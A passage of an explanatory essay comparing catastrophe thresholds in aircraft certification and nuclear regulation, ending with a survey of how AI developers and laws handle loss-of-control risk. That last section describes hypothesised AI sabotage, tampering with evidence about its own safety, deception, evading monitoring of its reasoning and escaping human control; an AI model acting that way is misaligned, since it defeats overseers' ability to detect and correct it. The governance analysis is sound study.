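IATA's announcement does not give the share of accidents that systems caused. If it were a tenth, as British regulators assumed, the rate of such accidents would be about 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, about an eleventh of the target, but that share was a rough estimate even in the 1960s. A current estimate would be hard to produce because, according to IATA, only 63 per cent of investigation reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 met the states' treaty obligations. In Africa the figure was 19 per cent.

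Even with a complete accident report, it can be hard to separate design failures from other causes. A runway excursion counts against the systems target if the brakes failed, but not if the aircraft landed too fast. The most common accidents of 2025 included tail strikes, landing gear events and runway excursions. A landing gear can collapse because of a design fault, a missed inspection or a hard landing. The FAA lets manufacturers assume that mechanics carry out reasonable tasks correctly, but manufacturers must consider foreseeable mistakes, so their analysis partly covers some maintenance errors. Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS relied on the crews to recover, so two analysts could agree on all the facts of the 737 MAX crashes while one blamed the design and the other blamed the crews.

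Meeting the total does not mean that each catastrophic failure condition meets its own limit of one in a billion. At about 77 million flight hours a year, the world's airlines need 13 years to fly a billion hours, and a single aircraft type needs much longer. Years without a crash therefore cannot confirm that an estimate was right, although one crash can show that it was badly wrong, as with the MAX. Vincent adds that the industry has no systematic process for checking certification assumptions over an aircraft's life. Engineers may revisit the original safety assessment after an accident, but Vincent would like them to update it continuously with flight data.

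### The chance that the analysis is flawed

If an analysis can be wrong, the probability it produces is incomplete. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked this out for very unlikely catastrophes of any kind. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives its probability only on the condition that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

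P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have one chance in 1,000 of happening if it is. The result is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the likeliest reason by far would be a mistake in the report.

They support the figure of one in 1,000 with evidence from other fields. One estimate is that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. These are loose comparisons for a safety case that a regulator has examined for years, although such a case also has far more steps than a drug chart.

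An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues multiply the chances that each one holds. The Fukushima model left out a tsunami as high as the one that struck, and nobody has blamed the accident on bad physics or arithmetic. MCAS passed its safety assessment because the model of how pilots would respond was wrong. Both errors were in the model, so rechecking the calculations would not have found them.

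When a risk is estimated at one in a billion, accounting for extra uncertainty almost always raises the estimate, because the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. With an ordinary estimate, extra uncertainty could just as well mean that the risk is lower than calculated.

Even a small chance of a serious flaw in the analysis can put a reactor over the limit. A design might have a calculated large release frequency of 10⁻⁷ but do no better than the historical 2 × 10⁻⁴ if the analysis were seriously flawed. With a one in 100 chance of such a flaw, the expected frequency is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, or four times the Finnish limit. The chance of a flaw would have to be below one in 500 for the design to pass, and no regulator can measure that chance. With the same one in 100 chance of a flaw, lowering the calculated frequency from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ would barely change the expected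 frequency.

### Margins, layers and learning

Engineers respond to this problem in three ways. One is to build in margins, which reduce P(X | not A), the probability of a disaster if the analysis is wrong. If a manufacturer cannot validate a critical assumption, the FAA tells it to make the analysis or the design more conservative, or to show that the conclusion would hold despite the uncertainty. The manufacturer may relax some of this conservatism later, for instance by inspecting less often, once service data supports it. Margins work well when the estimated failure rate is three times too low, but they help much less when a failure has a cause that nobody thought of.

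Independent layers of protection help when one layer fails. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted after operators interfered with the emergency cooling, but the containment held. Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to arguments, where adding a second independent one makes it less likely that all of them are flawed. But layers that are assumed to be independent can fail from the same cause. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators.

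The third reply is that engineers learn from accidents. Wheatley and colleagues cite a history of the safety rules that followed accidents. Loss of control of an experimental reactor in Idaho led to the requirement that reactors be designed so that a rise in power tends to slow the chain reaction. The Windscale fire of 1957 helped establish multiple barriers. After Three Mile Island, plants got full-scale simulators of their own control rooms, and Fukushima has led designers towards cooling that works for long periods without mains or generator power. But each lesson came after an accident, and the statistical evidence for learning is mixed. Rose and Sweeting found little or no evidence of it, depending on the database.

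*Resilient design in nuclear energy* (Ayoub, Wainwright and colleagues, 2024) notes that the largest release at Fukushima came from a failure to vent the containment of Unit 2, and argues that plants should prepare on the assumption that accidents may happen. This is a sensible response to model error because such preparations do not depend on anyone having predicted the cause.

Aviation offers some evidence that these protections work. If an aircraft has a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and one analysis in 1,000 is so wrong that the true rate is one in a million flight hours, the errors alone add 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which is the whole British allowance. Since all causes together now produce fatal accidents at roughly that rate, serious errors must be rarer than one in 1,000, less deadly, or corrected quickly. Unlike any calculation made before certification, the accident record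 includes the effects of flawed analyses.

### How much credit do the numbers deserve?

The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion probably explains little of the overall improvement in aviation safety. If flights last two hours, IATA's figures now give about 0.6 accidents per million flight hours, or 0.09 fatal ones, compared with Vincent's figure of four in the 1970s. If system failures caused a tenth of those four and have since disappeared, that would explain only 10 to 12 per cent of the fall. The percentage would be higher if systems had caused a larger share of the accidents, but most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere. The fatal accident rate also fell by more than a third in the past decade, while the limit stayed the same.

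The limit could still have helped keep system failures rare as aircraft became more complicated. Nobody can isolate its effect, because every comparable fleet that has followed the ban on single failures also had a numerical limit. The ban seems to contribute more, since it forces designers to add a second channel whatever failure probability they calculate. They then use the limit to help decide how reliable each channel must be and how often mechanics should check it.

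In nuclear power, risk studies have been more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating overall risk. The first large American study, in the 1970s, drew attention to small leaks and operator actions, which engineers had largely neglected. Both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island a few years later. By then the NRC had withdrawn its support for the study's overall risk figures. The risk model for Loviisa also revealed pipes and rooms that needed changing.

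The two industries also differ in how quickly they can find their mistakes. Airlines had 51 accidents to investigate in 2025, most of which killed nobody, and each could expose a bad assumption. Reactor operators study minor incidents too, but the last core melt was in 2011. They have to rely much more on analysis and have far fewer chances to check whether it is right.

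## Do these rules really put catastrophe ahead of everything else?

Both rules put preventing catastrophe ahead of everything else only until a design meets the safety standard, which makes them quasi-lexical. A designer may not miss the standard to cut costs, but a design that meets it can still have some chance of catastrophe, and cost then counts again. The rules differ in how much more they require once the standard is met.

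Strict lexical priority would demand far more than these rules do. If avoiding a crash had this priority over cheap tickets, a manufacturer would have to buy every part that made a crash even slightly less likely, at any price.

### Where the rules look absolute

The aviation rule has no cost-benefit exemption for catastrophic failure conditions. The FAA can grant exemptions from its design rules, but the applicant has to explain why safety would not suffer or how another measure would provide the same protection. The agency does consider cost elsewhere in its guidance (for example, it wants the monitors that detect failures to be "economically practicable"), but it attaches no such condition to the limit on catastrophic failures.

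The ban on catastrophic single failures does not rank designs by their chance of catastrophe, though it looks even more absolute because a manufacturer cannot satisfy it by calculating a low enough probability. The FAA would reject an aircraft that depends on the bolt described earlier, which breaks once in a trillion hours, but accept one that would crash if two independent parts failed together, which happens once in a billion hours. Someone who gave lexical priority to avoiding a crash, and believed both figures, would choose the aircraft with the bolt.

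The ban reflects doubt about such tiny probability estimates more than a judgment about how much a crash matters. The IAEA prefers physical impossibility for a similar reason, and that preference isn't absolute either, because a designer may instead show that a release is extremely unlikely.

### Where cost comes back in

Once a catastrophic failure condition meets the limit of one in a billion, the FAA does not generally require the manufacturer to make it rarer, even if that would be cheap. However, the manufacturer must eliminate significant latent (hidden) failures as far as practical, unless the aircraft would still meet its limits with the latent failure already present.

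Nuclear designers consider cost much earlier, because their duty is to take "reasonably practicable" measures. In the preface to its standards, the IAEA also acknowledges that decision makers must weigh the benefits of an activity against its radiation risks.

Regulators also tolerate some breaches. They let aircraft exceed the certification limit while awaiting repairs and older reactors fall short of the standard for new ones. Under strict lexical priority, the benefit of keeping aircraft and reactors in service could not justify either exception.

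The rules also exclude some causes of catastrophe. The aviation calculation omits sabotage and the probability of pilot error, although a crash can be just as deadly whatever its cause. Other rules cover these dangers, but regulators weigh costs when writing some of those rules. In 2011 the FAA introduced stricter limits on pilots' working hours but left out cargo airlines because it calculated that including them would cost more than the benefits were worth. A manufacturer may therefore have to pay to remove a tiny risk from a valve while a larger risk from tired pilots remains.

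### A threshold followed by trade-offs

The structure that results can be written as a choice between designs:

minimise C + k × L × p, subject to p ≤ t

Here C is the cost of a design, p is its probability of catastrophe, L is the value placed on the loss, and t is the threshold. The factor k is the extra weight given to safety once a design has passed.

With no threshold and k equal to 1, this is the ordinary expected value rule. As k grows without limit, the rule approaches lexical priority, because even a tiny reduction in p eventually outweighs any saving. In the safety rules, t is above zero and k is finite.

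Aviation rules set a separate threshold of about 10⁻⁹ for every catastrophic failure condition, along with the ban on single failures. Apart from the duty to deal with latent failures, k is close to zero for a design that passes, because the regulator requires nothing more. Manufacturers may still go further to protect their reputations. For practical elimination, the IAEA gives no single value of t, but k is clearly above zero because of the duty to take further practicable measures. The size of k depends on how much a regulator expects a company to spend for a given improvement, and British law sets one such standard.

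### Gross disproportion in Britain

The British test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the widow of a miner killed by a fall of earth sued his employer for not supporting that part of the tunnel. The Court of Appeal held that a precaution can be physically possible without being "reasonably practicable". But an employer could leave one out only by showing that the money, time or trouble involved was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown this.

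After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, built this test into a wider framework. HSE set out the framework in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988) and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For a member of the public, the framework uses the British limits given earlier, an annual risk of death of one in 10,000 and one in a million. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if the company has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable.

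The upper limit resembles the threshold t, but it isn't absolute, because the HSE allows an activity to continue above it for exceptional reasons. Below that limit, gross disproportion serves as k. The HSE has no fixed formula for gross disproportion, but at the Sizewell inquiry it suggested that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested a factor of two where the risk was low and ten where it was high.

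Suppose a new safety system would cut the chance of an accident killing 100 people from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ per year, at a plant with 40 years left to run. It would prevent

100 × (9 × 10⁻⁶) × 40 = 0.036 expected deaths

At £2 million per death, that is worth £72,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a system costing £500,000, but a factor of ten raises the justified spending to £720,000, so the company would have to install it. The company could still refuse one costing £2 million. (A real assessment would also count injuries, evacuation and contaminated land, which could raise the benefit a great deal.)

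A moderate disproportion factor can lead to the same choice as a threshold. In the earlier example of three plant designs, B cost $300 million more than A and reduced the expected loss from disaster by $49.5 million. Expected value favoured A, but any factor above about six favours B. Choosing C, which was safer still, would take a factor of more than 10,000. Gross disproportion therefore gives safety considerable extra weight but falls far short of giving it lexical priority.

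Limits on individual risk can miss accidents that kill many people at once, so British regulators have separate figures for such accidents. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now regulates British reactors, uses an upper level of 10⁻⁵ per year and an objective of 10⁻⁷ per year for accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people.

### Cost tests for American reactors

US law distinguishes more sharply between threshold and trade-off. In 1987, in a case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what "adequate protection" of the public requires, but may consider it when deciding whether to require more than that. The NRC rewrote its backfit rule, which governs changes to approved plants, to match the ruling.

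Under the 1988 rule, the NRC can order a change needed for adequate protection whatever it costs. For anything further, it has to find that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. To compare the two, NRC analysts put a price on radiation dose. Their figure since 2022 has been $5,200 per person-rem, a unit of dose summed over everyone exposed. They get it by multiplying a value of $9 million per death prevented by the estimated risk of death from cancer:

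$9,000,000 × 0.00058 ≈ $5,200

The American rule has no multiplier like the British one. A change that would bring $1 million of benefits and cost $3 million would normally fail the American test, but a British regulator using a factor of ten would require it. The NRC's commissioners can give weight to unquantified benefits, as their staff urged when recommending filtered vents after Fukushima. The commissioners refused to order the filters, which shows that severe accidents do not automatically take priority once a plant meets the legal minimum.

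| Rule | What cost cannot excuse | What happens beyond that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft certification | A catastrophic condition above the limit, or one caused by a single failure | Manufacturers remove latent failures as far as practical |
| Practical elimination | A large or early release that is neither impossible nor extremely unlikely | Designers take further reasonably practicable measures |
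| British tolerability framework | An unacceptable risk, except for exceptional reasons | Companies take further measures unless the cost is grossly disproportionate |
| US changes to approved reactors | A failure to provide adequate protection | The NRC can require substantial improvements that justify their cost |

The US rules depend heavily on where the NRC sets adequate protection, which has no single numerical definition. Cost is irrelevant for measures the NRC puts in that category, but an ordinary cost comparison can rule out any other measure. Boeing's decision to class MCAS as major instead of catastrophic mattered in much the same way.

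### Why strict priority fails under risk

Philosophers have studied the same choice between absolute rules and thresholds, mostly in debates about moral duties. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked how someone who believes an act is always wrong should behave when unsure whether they would be doing it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the problem to every theory that gives one reason lexical priority over another, and considered three possible answers.

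One way to put catastrophe first is to tolerate no risk of it at all. Since almost any action has some chance of leading to almost any outcome, this would forbid nearly everything, including every flight and every reactor. If lexical priority only ranks the options, the slightly safer design would always win and cost would hardly ever matter, because two designs almost never have exactly the same probability of catastrophe. Cancelling the project might also rank above both designs, since it might be safer than either.

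A rule that put avoiding catastrophe first only when the catastrophe was certain would never affect a decision, because no designer proposes an aircraft that is certain to crash.

The remaining answer is to set a threshold, as regulators do. Huemer objects that under a threshold, two acts can each be acceptable on their own but unacceptable together, even when neither affects the other's consequences.

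Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, describes the case that Jackson and Smith used to show this. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. Your moral theory tells you to shoot a deliberate killer but never an innocent person, and you can't be sure which they are. Suppose you may shoot if the chance of innocence is below 5 per cent, and for each skier, independently, it is 4 per cent. You may then shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is

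1 − 0.96² = 7.8 per cent

so you may not shoot both.

### Splitting one failure condition in two

The aviation limit has the same weakness. Suppose an aircraft could lose all braking during landing or a rejected take-off, and either would be catastrophic. Each has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If the manufacturer treats them as two failure conditions, both can pass, because the FAA allows each to exceed the limit by up to a factor of three. If it treats them as one, the total is 4 × 10⁻⁹, which exceeds that allowance.

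| How the analyst groups the failures | Probability per flight hour | Result with a factor of three allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of braking on landing | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Passes |
| Loss of braking during a rejected take-off | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Passes |
| Loss of braking in either phase | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | Fails |

The aircraft is identical in every row. Defining conditions by their effects limits this kind of splitting but doesn't prevent it, because analysts can describe an effect broadly or narrowly. Under the definition in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, they must consider the phase of flight, so they may have a legitimate reason to separate landing from take-off. A regulator could object to an obviously convenient split, but would need grounds other than the numerical limit.

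Disregarding very unlikely events, as the FAA's 1982 guidance allowed, has a similar problem. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring every possibility below some probability makes the decision depend on how the possibilities are divided. If an analyst divides a serious risk finely enough, every piece will fall below the cut-off.

### Can a threshold be repaired?

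Huemer thinks the obvious repair, limiting the total risk from a series of acts, fails once the series is long. If a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is below one in 10,000, a million convictions at just under that level would still punish about 100 innocent people. A strict limit on the total would therefore rule out almost any large justice system. It is also unclear whose acts should count towards the total. If each juror had a personal limit, one who had taken some risk in an earlier trial might need to be 99 per cent certain of guilt, while a new juror would need to be only 95 per cent certain.

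This objection is much weaker against a regulator than against an individual. A regulator can set a total limit in advance for one aircraft or one reactor and divide it among the parts, as British regulators did for Concorde. The IAEA's requirement to add up every sequence leading to a release also prevents splitting the risk within a reactor. Choosing the boundary is still difficult, since a limit per reactor does not address the combined risk in a country that builds a hundred.

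Another repair is to limit the risk to each person. In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier can end a war in either of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent, or he can destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent people. A limit of 10 per cent per person forbids shooting the man but permits destroying the city, because no resident faces more than a 10 per cent chance of death. This is a good argument for limiting large accidents as well as individual risk, as British regulators do.

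Tarsney tries to defend thresholds by judging each choice separately. If shooting each skier is permissible, then so is shooting both, without any check on the combined risk. Tarsney admits that this has an awkward result. If a single bullet would hit both skiers, firing it is permissible only if you also had the option of shooting them one at a time. Aircraft certification is similarly odd, because it can accept a total risk that comes from many separate conditions but reject the same total from one.

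Tarsney also argues for having a threshold at all, from the principle that one option is clearly better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels. In simple cases, this principle rules out a risky act only when the chance of breaking an absolute duty is 50 per cent or more. Tarsney accepts that this looks far too lax for a judge who might punish an innocent person, and that other principles may demand more caution. The argument shows that a threshold need not be arbitrary, but it gives a regulator no reason to choose one in a billion.

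Huemer's own solution is to drop lexical priority and give every reason a finite weight. If a certain catastrophe has weight W, a probability p of catastrophe has weight p × W. Splitting a risk then makes no difference, because two risks of 2 × 10⁻⁹ count for as much as one of 4 × 10⁻⁹. But someone has to choose W, and if it is low enough, a manufacturer could justify missing the safety standard on financial grounds.

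Other philosophers think lexical priority can be defended. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that it can give satisfactory guidance under risk if combined with neglected tools from decision theory. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* uses lexical rankings to put precaution against severe environmental harm into decision-theoretic form. The philosophical dispute isn't settled, but neither safety rule depends on it, because regulators do not treat their thresholds as moral absolutes. They need a way of grouping risks that everyone agrees on before the calculations begin, and a check on the total risk. The IAEA's method provides both within a single reactor, but aircraft certification has no check on the total.

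### Arbitrary lines

Tarsney also finds thresholds troubling because it seems odd that a 27 per cent chance of breaking a promise could be fine while a 28 per cent chance is strictly forbidden. An engineer could say the same about failure rates just below and just above the limit. The objection applies especially to the figure of one in a billion, which depends on the assumption that there are a hundred failure conditions.

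Regulators can make the limit less abrupt. The FAA does this to some extent by tolerating small excesses, although that creates a new limit at three in a billion. The British framework does it better, because companies must still reduce risks that are already below the upper limit, and the HSE expects them to spend proportionately more when the risk is high. Regulators therefore treat a design just inside the limit much like one just outside it, except that they can ban the latter as a last resort.

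A fixed limit, even an arbitrary one, also has practical advantages. A manufacturer knows what it has to achieve before it spends billions on a design, and a regulator can refuse a weak case without first agreeing on a monetary value for a disaster. This protects the regulator when rejection would be very expensive, as it would have been at Flamanville. But a fixed limit also tempts designers to stop as soon as they meet it, which is a good reason to require further practicable measures.

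### More machines, more accidents

A limit per flight hour or per reactor-year lets the total number of accidents grow with the industry. Suppose the world wanted no more than one large release from a reactor in 1,000 years, on average. With 400 reactors, each could have a large-release frequency of up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. With 1,200, the limit would fall to 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ per year. A design with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year would therefore meet the limit for 400 reactors but not for 1,200.

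The usual reply is that the benefits grow too. If air traffic doubles and the accident rate stays the same, twice as many people travel and each faces the same risk as before. Tightening the limit would also penalise latecomers. A country building its first reactor would have to meet a stricter standard because other countries already had reactors.

This reply is convincing when the harm falls mainly on people who chose the activity, as in most air crashes. It is weaker for a reactor release, which can force people to leave their homes even if they never used the electricity. It fails for a disaster that would end the activity and everything else, because nobody would be left to enjoy the gains from a larger fleet, so the limit on that kind of harm has to apply to the total risk.

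### When strict limits push people towards greater dangers

A safety rule can cause deaths if it makes people switch to something more dangerous. The FAA accepted this argument in 2005, when it decided not to require separate safety seats for children under two on aircraft. Parents would have had to buy extra tickets, and the agency expected some of them to drive instead.

In *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling on Commercial Airplanes*, Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) estimated that requiring child seats on aircraft would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in the United States. If the added cost led more than about 5 to 10 per cent of the affected families to drive instead, the extra road deaths would exceed the lives saved. Inconvenience can also lead people to drive. In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for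 Air Travel*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) found that baggage screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6 per cent, and that the resulting switch to driving probably led to more than 100 road deaths.

The figures for electricity are larger. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the reactor closures that followed Fukushima. Coal replaced much of the lost power, and they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

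Ten German reactors had closed by the end of 2017. At the historical rate of one reactor with a large release per 5,100 reactor-years, they would together have had about a 0.2 per cent chance of a release each year. An average release would therefore have to kill more than 500,000 people for the closures to have prevented as many deaths as they caused. This rough calculation leaves out evacuation and lost land, which matter a great deal, but 500,000 is far above the likely death toll of a release.

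These studies do not show that either catastrophe rule causes more deaths than it prevents. They measured the effects of child seats, baggage screening and a political decision to close working reactors. The one-in-a-billion limit may add little to ticket prices, and airlines might carry fewer passengers if people trusted aircraft less. Accidents also push people towards alternatives. Germany closed its reactors sooner because of the Fukushima accident, so better flood defences at that plant might have prevented many deaths from German coal.

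The objection counts heavily against strict lexical priority for catastrophes. Deaths from road crashes and air pollution happen separately, so they would fall under the lower-priority concern, and no number of them could justify even a slightly higher chance of a reactor accident. Under a quasi-lexical rule, regulators can consider these deaths when they set the threshold and again when they decide how much more to require. But a regulator responsible for a single industry may have little reason to count deaths in another. The FAA did so openly in its decision on child seats, which was unusual.

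## What risk of losing control of AI do developers and governments now accept?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a probability of losing control of AI that it would accept, and neither the European Union nor California requires one. Developers describe abilities that would make a model dangerous and promise safeguards for models that have them. Each company then decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

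Their documents mix three kinds of limit. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as replacing all of a company's researchers. A safeguard requirement is a protection the developer must maintain, such as Anthropic's filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity, such as aviation's limit of one in a billion.

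Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer should first state the risk it will tolerate. It should then model how harm could occur and work out which safeguards would keep the risk below that level once an AI model reaches a given capability. If it cannot achieve those safeguards, it should pause. A developer that skips the first step still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't tell what that level is.

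### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two capability thresholds related to loss of control. The first covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A system reaches this threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with evidence about its own safety.

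The second threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years of progress happen in one, and automation is a plausible cause. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, effective scale grows ninefold a year. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold (9²). In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes. It admitted that the threshold had been hard to define in practice.

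At the first threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. At the second, it should also argue that its models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic gives no number for "strong" or "unlikely".

Anthropic also doesn't promise to meet these standards alone. It recommends them for the whole industry. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that commitment, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued.

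Anthropic still makes some firm commitments, but they depend on its competitors. If it has a model past the automated research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make the strong argument. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will at least match their precautions. In other cases, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause. It will publish a report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

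Anthropic's argument is closer to weighing expected value than to aviation's rules, which give safety near-absolute priority. An aircraft manufacturer cannot excuse a catastrophic single failure by saying that a competitor would sell something worse. But the FAA binds the competitor too, so a manufacturer that waits for a better design doesn't lose the market to one that ignored the rule. Anthropic's argument is strongest where no such regulator exists. The company thinks third parties should ideally judge whether each developer's safety arguments are good enough.

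For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to be independent of the company's financial interests. The board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers would create anyway. Outside experts must review the report if a model has passed the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. These experts can publish their disagreement but have no veto.

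### OpenAI and others

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, overlaps with the earlier document and explains how OpenAI meets European and Californian law. OpenAI describes the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation.

The newer document sorts models into three tiers for loss of control.

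| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can hide what it is doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Complete complex tasks, but less well than an expert | Deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it to |
| 2 | Roughly match an expert on long, complex work | Reliably evades many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |

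OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. It will not deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI says it also estimates the probability of harm from loss of control, but the framework contains neither the estimates nor the maximum probability that a complete risk threshold would need.

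OpenAI treats doubt more strictly. It assumes that a test shows the least a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. It has also treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports such a case from August, when the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in an upcoming model called Astra. This resembles the burden of proof in aircraft certification, but unlike the FAA, OpenAI has no published limit to apply once a model crosses the threshold.

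The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticizes the 2025 document because its sections on safeguards mostly omit how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The post therefore concludes that the document is not much of a commitment. Under the document, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can overrule the leadership.

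Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, takes a similar approach. A model reaches one of its thresholds when it has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that, without further safeguards, the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Internal councils judge whether the company's response to a model reaching the threshold is adequate, and the framework gives no tolerable probability of losing control.

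xAI did publish a number for loss of control in August 2025. It said it would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test, in which models are pressured to lie. Anyone can check that figure, which is more than can be said for "acceptable levels". But it is a test score, and nobody has shown what chance of losing control corresponds to a model that lies 49 per cent of the time.

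### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues of the nonprofit SaferAI evaluated the frameworks of 12 developers in December 2025. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion.

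| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Risk tolerance falls under the area in the fourth row, where copying others would help least. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues would have accepted a measurable condition stated in words, so missing probabilities alone do not explain the low scores.

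They also found safeguards against loss of control badly underdeveloped, because most companies described research they hoped to do instead of measures they would take. Several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the whole industry. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

The evaluators scored written commitments, so a company with good unwritten practices would score badly, and one that broke its promises could score well. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. SaferAI produced the benchmark, so a company that disagrees with its view of risk management will also disagree with its scores. The frameworks have also changed since the evaluation. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later, and OpenAI has introduced its governance framework. The finding on risk tolerance still appears to hold for both companies, because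 neither has since published a maximum probability.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, and developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control. For each risk, the developer must explain how it decides what is acceptable. Normally it defines measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached, and it must allow a safety margin. It may add probability estimates. If a risk is unacceptable by the developer's own criteria, the developer may not go ahead until it has reduced that risk.

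California's SB 53 is less demanding about what risk is acceptable. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk and when they would act on it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The causes it lists include a model evading its developer's control. The law sets no probability above which a developer has to stop.

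Both systems therefore enforce standards that the companies write. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of fines gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. It would be much harder to accuse a company of breaking a promise of "acceptable levels" of risk than a promise to keep the yearly chance of losing control below one in 100,000. The FAA avoids this problem by writing the standard itself.

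The severity figures also put an incident that kills 51 people in the same class as one that permanently ends human control. The aviation scale likewise has no class above catastrophic, but that matters less for aircraft because a crash can kill only a limited number of people.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the US Department of Energy test advanced models and collect its own evidence on how likely loss of control is. Developers that refused to take part could not deploy their models. This bill, too, sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable.

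### A shared limit on capability

In late 2026 the companies began to discuss limits that would apply to all of them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to measure progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed agreeing on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*.

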